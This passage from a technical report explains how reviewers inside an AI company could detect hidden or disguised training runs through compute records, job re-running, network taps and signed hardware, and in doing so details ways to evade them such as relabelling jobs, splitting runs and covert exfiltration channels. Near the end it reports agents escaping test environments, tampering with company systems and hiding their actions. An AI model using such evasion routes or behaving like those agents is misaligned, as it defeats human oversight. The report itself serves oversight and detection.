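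The network traffic from these changes is easier to miss. If a 70-billion-parameter model received new weights every ten minutes, each copy would receive 140 GB, an average of 0.23 GB per second. That is less than 1% of the traffic in the earlier gradient exchange example. Gholipour and colleagues describe a system that reduces the traffic further by sending only the weights that changed, fewer than 2% in each cycle, which makes the transfers about seven times faster.

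The cycle's length would make it hard to detect from power measurements. The tracker built by Kimpson and colleagues looks for rhythms that repeat about once a second and analyses five minutes of data at a time, which is shorter than the cycles in *CantoneseLLM v2*. It might still detect the update phase if that phase contained many synchronised steps, but nobody has tested this.

The records can also help distinguish training from other work. Gholipour and colleagues point out that training software chooses its tasks in advance and often repeats them, whereas a serving system has to answer whatever arrives. Training software also needs the probability the model gave to each token. These signs aren't enough on their own, because a genuine synthetic data job may also repeat questions and score the answers. But it doesn't send its answers to a training job within minutes and get back a changed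 model.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers typically discard rollouts after each round of updates, so a job recorded as synthetic data generation that used a lot of compute and saved no text could be reinforcement learning. The same paper examines whether what the model learned can be recovered from saved rollouts. If it can, a dataset that insiders kept from a secret run might help them train another model later. A reviewer who found such a dataset would need to know which version of which model wrote each part.

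None of the single-chip or telemetry studies tested reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might flag all of it, because they trained it to catch mixtures of training and inference. That would be correct but wouldn't help a company that runs reinforcement learning every day. The reference for Kimpson's detector would need to include reinforcement learning, which could make it miss hidden training. The detector also flagged a run that discarded all its updates, as well as real training, so an alarm doesn't show whether any model changed.

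Insiders who wanted to improve an existing model might well choose reinforcement learning. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the successful long-answer reinforcement learning runs used 1,697 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. If a frontier company divided its compute similarly, most of a secret improvement run could look like inference.

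### Which computation counts as training in law

European rules treat synthetic data generation as part of training in many cases. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and puts extra duties on its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain which compute counts toward that threshold.

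| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data used in training, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No |
| Failed synthetic data experiments | No |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | No |
| Training a model that scores answers | No |

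If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100. Its guidelines don't mention rollouts, but these are usually private text that the model trains on, so the same rule seems to cover them. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. For models below the higher threshold, only computation that contributes directly to weight updates counts, so generating the same text may count toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

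The counting rule gives companies a reason to keep records of discarded text, which would help a reviewer. It also gives them a reason to label a borderline job as evaluation, since evaluation doesn't count. If a team tests a model on programming problems and later trains on its best answers, the original label would be wrong even though nobody meant to hide anything. A reviewer who finds such a case should check when the team decided to train on the answers.

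The reported totals are too imprecise to expose a hidden run, because the Commission accepts an error of 30%. For a reported total of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is three times the 10²⁵ threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says the guidelines aren't legally binding, although it bases its enforcement on them. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. This can include using a model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights, but a model that a few insiders kept for themselves might not qualify.

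*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A model can become more capable by spending more computation on each answer, without any change to its weights. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below a legal threshold. The paper finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference computation.

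The argument is a better criticism of legal thresholds than a reason to stop looking for hidden training. A new model still requires weight updates, however much of the work comes before them. But the machines that perform the updates may be a small part of the project, so finding them won't reveal its full size. A reviewer who finds an unexplained training job should trace where its data came from and add the accelerator-hours spent generating that data to the job's total.

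## A large run divided among small experiments

Small experiments also involve training, so signs of training on a cluster recorded as running them don't show that a large run is hidden there. The reviewer has to find out whether jobs with different names and owners are training the same model.

A thousand jobs of 10²³ FLOP add up to 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the example run. Each needs about 83,000 accelerator-hours, or 38 H100s for 90 days, which would not look unusual at a large AI company. But a thousand unrelated experiments produce a thousand small models, each trained with only 10²³ FLOP. To produce one frontier model, the developer has to combine the training done in separate jobs. The jobs can exchange updates while they run, pass weights from one to the next, or train separate models that the developer later merges or uses to train another. Updates have to cross the network or pass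 through shared storage, a job that continues another's work has to load the earlier job's weights, and a merged model is made from the weights of several others.

The size of the model also limits how small the jobs can be. A model with 500 billion parameters has 8 TB of training state at 16 bytes per parameter. Each of the thousand jobs has 38 H100s, with only 3 TB of memory in total. A full copy needs at least 100 H100s, so 38,000 chips could train at most 380 copies at once. Smaller jobs could each hold part of the model, but they would have to exchange activations constantly.

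A reviewer can therefore compare the size of each model with the compute used in its experiment. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 10²³ FLOP suits a model with about 29 billion parameters. The same compute would train a 500-billion-parameter model on only 33 billion tokens. Few researchers would want to train such a large model on so little text, and its checkpoints would be 17 times larger than the smaller model's.

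### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in cloud computing, where a customer might divide a run to avoid a reporting rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) compared this tactic to "structuring" in finance, in which criminals split large transactions to stay below a reporting limit. It suggested that cloud providers share information to identify customers who buy from several of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, detection is difficult without such sharing.

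Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that a training run divided into small jobs can be detected under five conditions: fewer than ten providers are capable of frontier training; they record basic measurements of each job; they know who their customers are; they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator; and developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

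One proposed method counts a job as possible training if its total computation, speed or network bandwidth exceeds a set limit. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the suggested limit on total computation is 10²⁴ FLOP per job, to allow for runs split into many jobs. The software then adds up each customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer if the total computation passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

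Seferis and Fist reason that a disguise can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. That is too strong for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it. They also didn't test the method on job records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, so it fails if customers can disguise training as something else.

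Inside an AI company, that condition matters less, because the records already list the jobs as training. The records are also all in one place. The difficulty is deciding which jobs to add together. The cloud method adds up each customer's jobs, but here there is only one customer, so it would add up every job. If half of the illustrative fleet of 500,000 accelerators runs experiments, those experiments use enough compute for six or seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days.

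Adding up compute by team or budget helps only a little. A large team's legitimate work could exceed any useful limit, and insiders could spread a run across several teams. One concern in the cloud proposals is that customers could hide behind shell companies, and the closest equivalent here would be charging jobs to another team or to an automated account. A manager whose budget paid for hundreds of unfamiliar jobs would probably complain, but a compute total is good evidence of a hidden run only when the jobs share weights or updates.

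### Passing weights from one job to the next

Running the pieces in sequence does not reduce what the model learns. Long training runs already stop and restart from checkpoints, so insiders would only have to give each piece a different name. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest way to split a run.

Dividing a large run among small experiments hides its total computation but not its speed. To finish in 90 days, the run still needs 38,000 H100s at every moment, so a thousand equal jobs run one after another would each occupy all of them for just over two hours. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take 900 days. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at current rates of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips, better methods and more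 money.

Each job after the first has to load the previous job's weights, and normally its optimiser state too. If the storage logs are missing or unreliable, the job's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, offers another check. A new model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives them all roughly equal probability, so its loss starts near

ln(128,000) ≈ 11.8

If an experiment was supposed to start from scratch but its loss began near 2, it almost certainly inherited weights from an earlier model. Many legitimate experiments also start from existing weights, but their records should name the parent model.

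A reviewer could use these records to build a family tree of the company's models. For each set of saved weights, the reviewer would add up the compute of every job that contributed to it, counting each job once. A genuine experiment should have either a small total or an official model among its ancestors. A model with 10²⁵ FLOP of unofficial training in its ancestry needs an explanation, however many jobs the work was divided among. If someone has falsified the name of a parent model, the statistical comparison in *Training Leaves Traces* might reveal the true relationship.

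The tree is less useful against insiders who secretly alter the company's own model. They could do that within a single experiment that has an official parent, so its ancestry would look normal.

### Training with little communication

Parallel jobs once needed fast links to train one model together. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, greatly reduces that need. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and train it for many steps on different data, without contact. They then average how far their weights have moved:

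average change = sum of (starting weights − current weights) ÷ number of copies

The groups use the average to update the shared model, and each then resumes training from the updated version. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original DiLoCo experiments cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss in performance.

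The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with two earlier ones trained over the internet. Consilience used a different method of reducing communication. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
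| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |

Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023, scored 65.6% on the same test. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Covenant-72B also used only about a 200th of the compute of the example run and a thousandth of Grok 4's. Epoch AI expects projects that pool computers over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade, mainly because they can't gather enough chips. That limit doesn't apply to a frontier company, which already has the chips.

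Google DeepMind has further reduced the need for coordination. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. In real training runs, its models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

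Efficiency falls as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight copies instead of one requires 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. In the table, each further eightfold increase is assumed to multiply the compute by 1.5 again, for a 90-day run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Copies training in parallel | H100s per copy | Total H100s | Share of a 500,000-chip fleet |
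|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 38,000 | 38,000 | 7.6% |
| 8 | 7,100 | 57,000 | 11% |
| 64 | 1,300 | 86,000 | 17% |
| 512 | 250 | 128,000 | 26% |

The true penalty may be lower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that eight copies matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Rahman expects the penalty to shrink as models grow. But Rahman's estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well hundreds of copies of a frontier model would train together. A cautious reviewer should assume that splitting a run eight ways carries almost no penalty. Even then, each piece would occupy about 4,750 chips for 90 days, which is too large to pass as a small experiment.

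### What remains of checks based on fast links

An alarm triggered by heavy traffic between jobs could miss this kind of training. Lidin and colleagues limited each site's upload speed to 110 megabits (about 14 MB) per second, roughly a two-thousandth of the rate in the earlier gradient-exchange example. Sites spent about 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of computation.

Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting links between pods to 1 megabit per second, which is still about a hundredth of the upload speed in that run. But the safety margin is shrinking, because they allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic and Covenant-72B has already cut traffic by a factor of a few thousand.

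Small clusters are also harder to dismiss as harmless. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Rahman also favours memory limits, along with chip tracking and whistleblower programmes, and thinks monitoring internet traffic will probably fail. An AI company already has an inventory of its chips, so it can check directly which jobs share data.

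Unrelated experiments shouldn't exchange weight updates, so even a small exchange can be suspicious. An update to a 500-billion-parameter model is 2 TB in 32-bit numbers. With Covenant-72B's compression of about 146 times, it would still be 14 GB, and every copy of the model would have to send an update that size repeatedly.

The jobs may exchange updates through an intermediary. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded their updates to online storage, and the others downloaded them. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the copies send pieces of their weights to a central program that runs on ordinary processors, so an inventory of accelerators wouldn't include the machine that holds the shared model. A reviewer should therefore look for any folder or server that many supposedly separate jobs both write to and read from. Separate experiments often read the same dataset, but they rarely need one another's output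 while still running.

Timing is becoming less reliable as evidence. Seferis and Fist expected the copies to exchange data at regular intervals, but Decoupled DiLoCo lets them work at different speeds, drop out and return. It can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In one test, the number of copies rose from 4 to as many as 16 when spare chips were available, which cut the training time by 38%. This makes scattered idle hours more useful for a hidden run than they would be with conventional training.

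Companies have legitimate reasons to adopt these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, although it predicts that developers will build larger single sites first. Once a company trains its official models this way, insiders will already have the software for a hidden run. The company should then record each official run as one project and list all of its jobs, so that any other group of jobs exchanging updates stands out.

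### Merging models after training

Insiders could avoid exchanging updates altogether by training separate models and combining them at the end. The simplest way is to average their weights, but the average can be worse than either model. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. Two models may descend into neighbouring valleys, and the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill that separates them. DiLoCo has a milder version of this problem. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which less communication means the copies merge less well.

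Branch-Train-MiX, a 2024 method, trains several copies of one starting model on different subjects, then puts most of the separately trained parts side by side as experts in a larger model instead of averaging them. A final round of training teaches the combined model which expert to use. Seferis and Fist say this kind of nearly independent training is the one case their method would miss. They add that frontier developers had only trained such experts together, so it is unclear whether training them separately would work at that scale.

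An internal reviewer has a better chance than a cloud provider of noticing a large run divided this way. The expert models all start from the same checkpoint, and the last job has to load all of them before training the combined model, so records of which checkpoints each job loaded would show many branches joining in one job.

In distillation, a new model is trained on the outputs of other models without reusing their weights, so checking weights alone would miss the connection between them. But the outputs usually pass through storage, and the new model still needs its own training run. That run probably can't be small if the new model is meant to be much better than the small models it learned from.

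### What real experiments look like

Frontier companies rarely publish their experiment records, but the language model project Marin does. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes how the project makes its code, experiments and training logs public. Marin's largest run trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for each token.

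Before starting that run, the team trained four smaller models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), these took about 1% of the compute planned for the full run. The team used them to measure how loss fell as compute increased, and changed the training method after finding abnormal gradients. Marin also publishes its failed experiments.

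An earlier Marin model used 10²³ FLOP, the same amount of compute as one of the thousand jobs. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the model's loss came within 1% of the team's preregistered prediction. An honest experiment of this size can therefore have a stated question, a forecast and a result that other people use.

Researchers comparing two designs usually keep the data the same and change the settings, whereas the copies of the model in a DiLoCo run use the same settings but train on different data.

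| | Separate experiments | Parts of one hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Vary, to test something | Nearly identical |
| Training data | Often the same | Different shares of one dataset |
| Length | Many stop early | Most continue as long as they are useful |
| Final weights | Often unused after testing | Another job loads or merges them |
| Written result | Supports a decision | Missing, or has little to do with the job |

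Early stopping makes a thousand full-length experiments especially unlikely. Suppose researchers start a thousand jobs, stop the worse half each time the remaining jobs double in length, and let the last two reach 10²³ FLOP each. This would use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of what a thousand full-length jobs would need.

Every row has innocent exceptions. Researchers repeat the same experiment to see how much the result varies by chance, and some experiments test different data. Marin is also unusually open, whereas a busy team at a private company may never write up a failed idea. These signs are better for choosing which jobs to examine than for accusing anyone.

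The reviewer needs to examine only a few jobs. If 250,000 chips are running experiments and 38,000 of them are being used for the hidden run, 20 jobs chosen at random in proportion to their accelerator-hours have a 96% chance of including at least one part of it. If splitting the run raised its needs to 128,000 chips, five jobs would give a 97% chance. The reviewer would then compare each job's code, parent weights and files with its stated purpose, and ask who used the result. Insiders could invent a convincing result for one experiment, but inventing hundreds would be much harder because colleagues would expect to learn something from them.

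## Re-running declared work and keeping the measurements independent

A reviewer can test a job's record by re-running some of the work. If the record says that a cluster spent Tuesday evaluating a model, the same model and questions should give the same answers on another machine. Partial re-running doesn't require the reviewer to recognise training. It exposes entries for work that never took place, as long as the record is detailed enough for the reviewer to repeat the work.

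### Registering a job and repeating part of it

Cankaya has designed a system of this kind for a treaty between rival states. A simpler version for a company would have four steps:

1. When a job starts, its owner enters the code, weights, input data and settings in a registry, along with the accelerators the job will use.
2. While the job runs, software hashes its outputs and some intermediate results and sends the hashes to someone outside the team. The team keeps the files.
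3. Later, the reviewer picks an accelerator and a moment at random, looks up which job the registry lists there, and asks for its files.
4. The reviewer checks the files against the hashes, repeats a short stretch of the work on trusted machines and compares the results.

The stretch could run from one checkpoint to the next for training, or cover a few requests for inference. The team sends out the hashes before the reviewer chooses an entry, so it can't wait to see which one will be checked and produce genuine files only for that entry.

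Cankaya treats a missing file, or one that doesn't match its hash, as a failure in itself. A result that doesn't repeat calls for an investigation, because the cause could be a wrongly recorded setting or a technical fault. The design keeps the expected answer from the machine that repeats the work. A small trusted computer sends that machine only the inputs and compares the results itself, so a reviewer could use the company's own accelerators for the heavy arithmetic.

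If a fraction f of accelerator-hours has false entries and the reviewer checks m random samples, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The calculation is the same as for randomly placed current probes, so 60 samples have a 99% chance of catching the example run, which takes 7.6% of the illustrative fleet's hours. The chance depends on the run's share of the fleet's hours, not on the fleet's size. The table shows how many samples a reviewer would need for a 95% chance of catching different 90-day runs.

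| Hidden run | Share of accelerator-hours | Samples needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, illustrative fleet | 7.6% | 38 |
| Size of Grok 4, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 11% | 26 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, same OpenAI fleet | 2.2% | About 135 |
| 1% of Grok 4's compute, same OpenAI fleet | 0.11% | About 2,700 |

The last row describes the kind of run that could be used to secretly alter an existing model. Compute accounting has no realistic chance of detecting it, but a few thousand automated checks might.

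The reviewer has to draw samples by accelerator-hour, not by job. If the registry lists a million jobs and the hidden run consists of 100 of them, a random sample of 60 jobs would have only a 0.6% chance of including any of those 100.

The formula also assumes that every false entry fails its check. If only half failed, 60 samples would still have a 90% chance of catching the example run. But the check can't detect a false entry if only the job's stated purpose is false. If insiders registered the parts of a large run as small experiments, with their real code and weights, re-running each part would reproduce its results exactly. But the registry would hold hashes of the weights that each job loaded and saved, so a reviewer could trace which jobs trained the same model.

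### Honest jobs that don't repeat exactly

Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the answer is 1,010. GPUs often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so an honestly declared run can give slightly different results when it is repeated.

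When a reviewer re-runs inference, a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The reviewer can avoid this by giving the model the recorded answer and checking whether it would plausibly have chosen each token.

Exact repetition may also be possible. Baker and colleagues list six causes of differences between inference runs, including random token choices and memory faults, and give a remedy for each. Cankaya argues that a company would need to record only the type of chip, the weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last changes during serving. Cankaya has reproduced a GPU's rounding in software for a four-billion-parameter model, but the program isn't yet efficient.

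Differences in training can build up from one step to the next. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much gradients differed when they repeated honest training on ten GPUs, and used the results to set a limit on acceptable differences. With fixed training settings, the limit wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. When they reused it with different datasets, GPUs and other settings, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055% but reached 1.1% in the worst case. None of the five kinds of attack they tested succeeded.

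Those tests concerned contractors who cut corners or planted flaws during post-training. Passing off a training run as inference should produce a much larger mismatch. But even rare false rejections add up over a whole audit. If each of 60 samples had a 0.5% chance of being falsely rejected, an honest company would fail at least one check in about a quarter of its audits. A reviewer should therefore repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

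### Hidden work beside honest work

Reproducing a job's declared result doesn't confirm its recorded hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to overstate the compute a job used: counting the same work more than once, declaring calculations that the chips never perform, and choosing inference whose results someone could predict with less compute. They suggest searching for duplicates, inspecting the code and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect the unnecessary calculations to be the hardest to detect.

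The reviewer should also time the repeated work. An operator could free enough of the illustrative fleet for the example run by adding 8% to the recorded hours of every job, and every output would still match. Running hidden work on the same chips as an honest job would have a similar effect, because it would slow the honest job down.

Averaging over many jobs can reveal this. Suppose the ratio of recorded time to measured time varies by about 20% from one honest job to another. Over 60 jobs, the uncertainty in the average is

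20% ÷ √60 ≈ 2.6%

An 8% overstatement would then be noticeable. But if the trusted machines were 8% faster for an innocent reason, such as newer software, honest records would look just as inflated. The trusted machines must therefore match the originals closely, and the reviewer should compare several clusters before concluding that any is hiding work.

### What re-running costs and whom it exposes

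Repeating the samples is cheap. Re-running 60 one-hour stretches of jobs that each use 1,000 accelerators would take 60,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.006% of the illustrative fleet's quarterly capacity. At $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour, that would cost $90,000 to $180,000, compared with at least $125 million for the hidden run.

Keeping detailed evidence during training can take much more time and storage. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* divides a job into blocks of layers and training steps, and saves the numbers that pass between blocks so that a reviewer can re-run any block separately. This slowed fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, and required 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

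Su and colleagues saved evidence only every 2,000 steps, which reduced storage by a factor of almost 2,000, but their method still added 14.3% to the computation. If half the illustrative fleet did training, the same overhead would occupy about 36,000 accelerators, nearly as many as the example run uses. A company would probably do better to use the checkpoints it already saves and accept less precise checks. Cankaya thinks a verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

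Secrecy is less of an obstacle inside a company than in a treaty, except with customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping prompts for only a few days, or keeping a small random sample. The verifier could choose the sample from a list of hashes without seeing any text. The company shouldn't learn which requests were chosen until it has answered them. Otherwise, it could do the declared work only for requests in the sample. Storing prompts would cost roughly 0.01% as much as processing them.

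### Fingerprints of network traffic

The registry depends on what job owners enter, so a reviewer needs independent evidence to compare it with. Network taps that copy and hash the data on a cable could provide some. In Cankaya's design, the taps are simple devices with fixed circuits, and the company keeps a list of what each series of hashes represents. The hashes reveal nothing about the content, but they prevent anyone from rewriting the traffic record later. If someone deletes the data behind a hash, the company can't answer a challenge about it unless it can reproduce the data exactly.

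For inference, Cankaya suggests that taps could surround each pod of a few hundred accelerators instead of the whole building. This would be more useful against a hidden run whose model stays in the building, because 38,000 chips in separate pods would have to exchange weight updates through the taps, and the company would have to explain that traffic. This works only if the pods have no other connections.

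Clusters that openly train models are harder to monitor, because gradients legitimately travel among thousands of chips. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or cover its fastest internal links. At 100 GB per second, a single tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to use such samples to verify that a cluster ran only its declared code.

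The taps would not completely stop insiders from smuggling out a finished model either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small differences between honest re-runs of the same work leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send a 1 TB model in under three days. Making re-runs match the original exactly would remove most of that capacity.

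### Signed readings and sealed chips

Devices could protect telemetry by signing each reading with a secret key that administrators can't copy. A valid signature shows which device produced the reading and that nobody has changed it since. Numbering the readings would reveal gaps, and timestamping them would make old ones harder to reuse. But a signature can't show that a sensor is attached to the right cable.

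Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job. Whenever a chip started, it would load approved software that would record the code and data each job used and count the certificates, so that the verifier could notice if one disappeared. A limited version of these certificates exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current and next-generation AI chips are secure enough for this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this type.

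Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system, FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could inspect all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the chip. A group of these chips could jointly certify that none of them had ever helped train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else about their work.

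Such a certificate would show directly whether a hidden frontier run had taken place, but only for chips with the new hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

The methods had reached very different stages by late 2026.

| Method | Demonstrated or in use | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running training | Software tested on fine-tuning, including a 14-billion-parameter model | A test on a frontier run |
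| Exact re-running of inference | Demonstration with a four-billion-parameter model | Faster software |
| Hashing all network traffic | Ordinary network taps and a slow simulation | The complete device |
| Current sensors | Research servers with probes | Tests on many chips at once |
| Signed job certificates | Limited open-source version | More secure AI chips |
| FlexHEG | Published designs | Working, attack-tested hardware |

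Ordinary network taps are a mature technology. Cankaya gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp stock exchange traffic. But when Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway they propose, it handled only 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect purpose-built hardware to be fast enough and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Electrical current sensors are further along than the gateway. Kimpson made his measurements on equipment from Amodo Design, a company that provides GPUs fitted with sensors for security research.

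Most of this hardware is meant to withstand a hostile government. A company worried about a few insiders could start by copying its logs in real time to storage that the cluster team can't edit. Someone could still forge a reading at its source, but they couldn't change the record after learning what the reviewer was looking for.

### Who can change the records

An AI company already has many of the records a reviewer would need. Who controls them varies by company, but the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

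| Record | Who can usually change it | Possible copy outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler: owner, label, machines and times | Job owners choose the label, and administrators can edit the rest | Usually none |
| Files and storage logs | Job owners can delete files, and storage administrators can edit logs | Cloud supplier's logs |
| Network counters | Network engineers | Cloud supplier's counters |
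| Chip telemetry | Whoever controls the host computer | Cloud supplier's readings |
| Facility power | Building operators | Electricity company's meter |
| Bills for chips and tokens | Finance staff | Suppliers' and customers' accounts |

The records that are hardest for a small group to change contain the least information about individual jobs. An electricity meter can't show who owned a job, while the scheduler's label is easy to read but also easy to falsify. A reviewer should therefore check the totals and timing in the internal records against the outside ones.

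*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit based on outside records. Cloud providers would use their allocation logs, bills and usage figures to calculate each customer's total compute, then report it to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on certain foreign customers, but a reviewer could also use the figures alongside the suppliers' invoices.

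They wouldn't show how the customer used that compute. A company that rents a whole cluster assigns the jobs with its own software, so the provider may see only one long reservation. Reporting twice a year is also slow. A 90-day run that started just after one report would end three months before the next. And if a company owns its data centres, the only outside record may be of its electricity supply.

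AI agents can also threaten a company's records. OpenAI said in August 2026 that some of its agents had broken into its own systems during internal tests, and that some had tried to conceal what they did. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with company systems. If an agent can edit the scheduler, insiders could use the agent to relabel a hidden run, or blame it for a label they changed themselves. Agents that manage a cluster should therefore be unable to alter the reviewer's copy of the logs.

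### Keeping a large run going

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days, according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues cite. That is about one interruption per 51,000 accelerator-hours. At the same rate, a run on 38,000 chips would have 18 interruptions a day, or about 1,600 in 90 days.

Software can restart a job automatically after a chip fails, and the technician who replaces the chip doesn't need to know what it was computing. These interruptions would still leave repair requests and restart times in records that other people keep. They could also help expose a run divided among supposedly separate experiments. A broken chip should stop only the experiment using it, so if jobs with different owners keep stopping and restarting together, they may be parts of one run. However, a network fault can also stop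 unrelated jobs, and training methods that let copies of a model work independently would weaken the pattern.

It is unclear how few people could manage such a run. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three technical reports:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

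These lists cover much more than keeping the machines running, and insiders could reuse the data and software their colleagues had already prepared. A hidden run would therefore need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the staff needed for AI development, which would make whistleblowers less likely.

They suggest letting employees check their employer's declarations about their own work. Inside a company, the reviewer could show each engineer the registry entries under their name and ask whether they recognise them. Someone whose project had been used to hide another job might notice that the hours declared for it were too high, even without knowing about the hidden run. The reviewer should meet privately with everyone in the relevant teams for the same length of time, so that nobody can identify a whistleblower from the schedule.

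When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation first, then taking more samples from the suspicious area, and only then demanding more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier could ask the operator to shut down its clusters during the investigation. That would be very disruptive for a country, but a company could pause one suspicious job, save its files and restart it the next day if the explanation held up. The reviewer would need the authority to order the pause without approval from the executive who controls the cluster.
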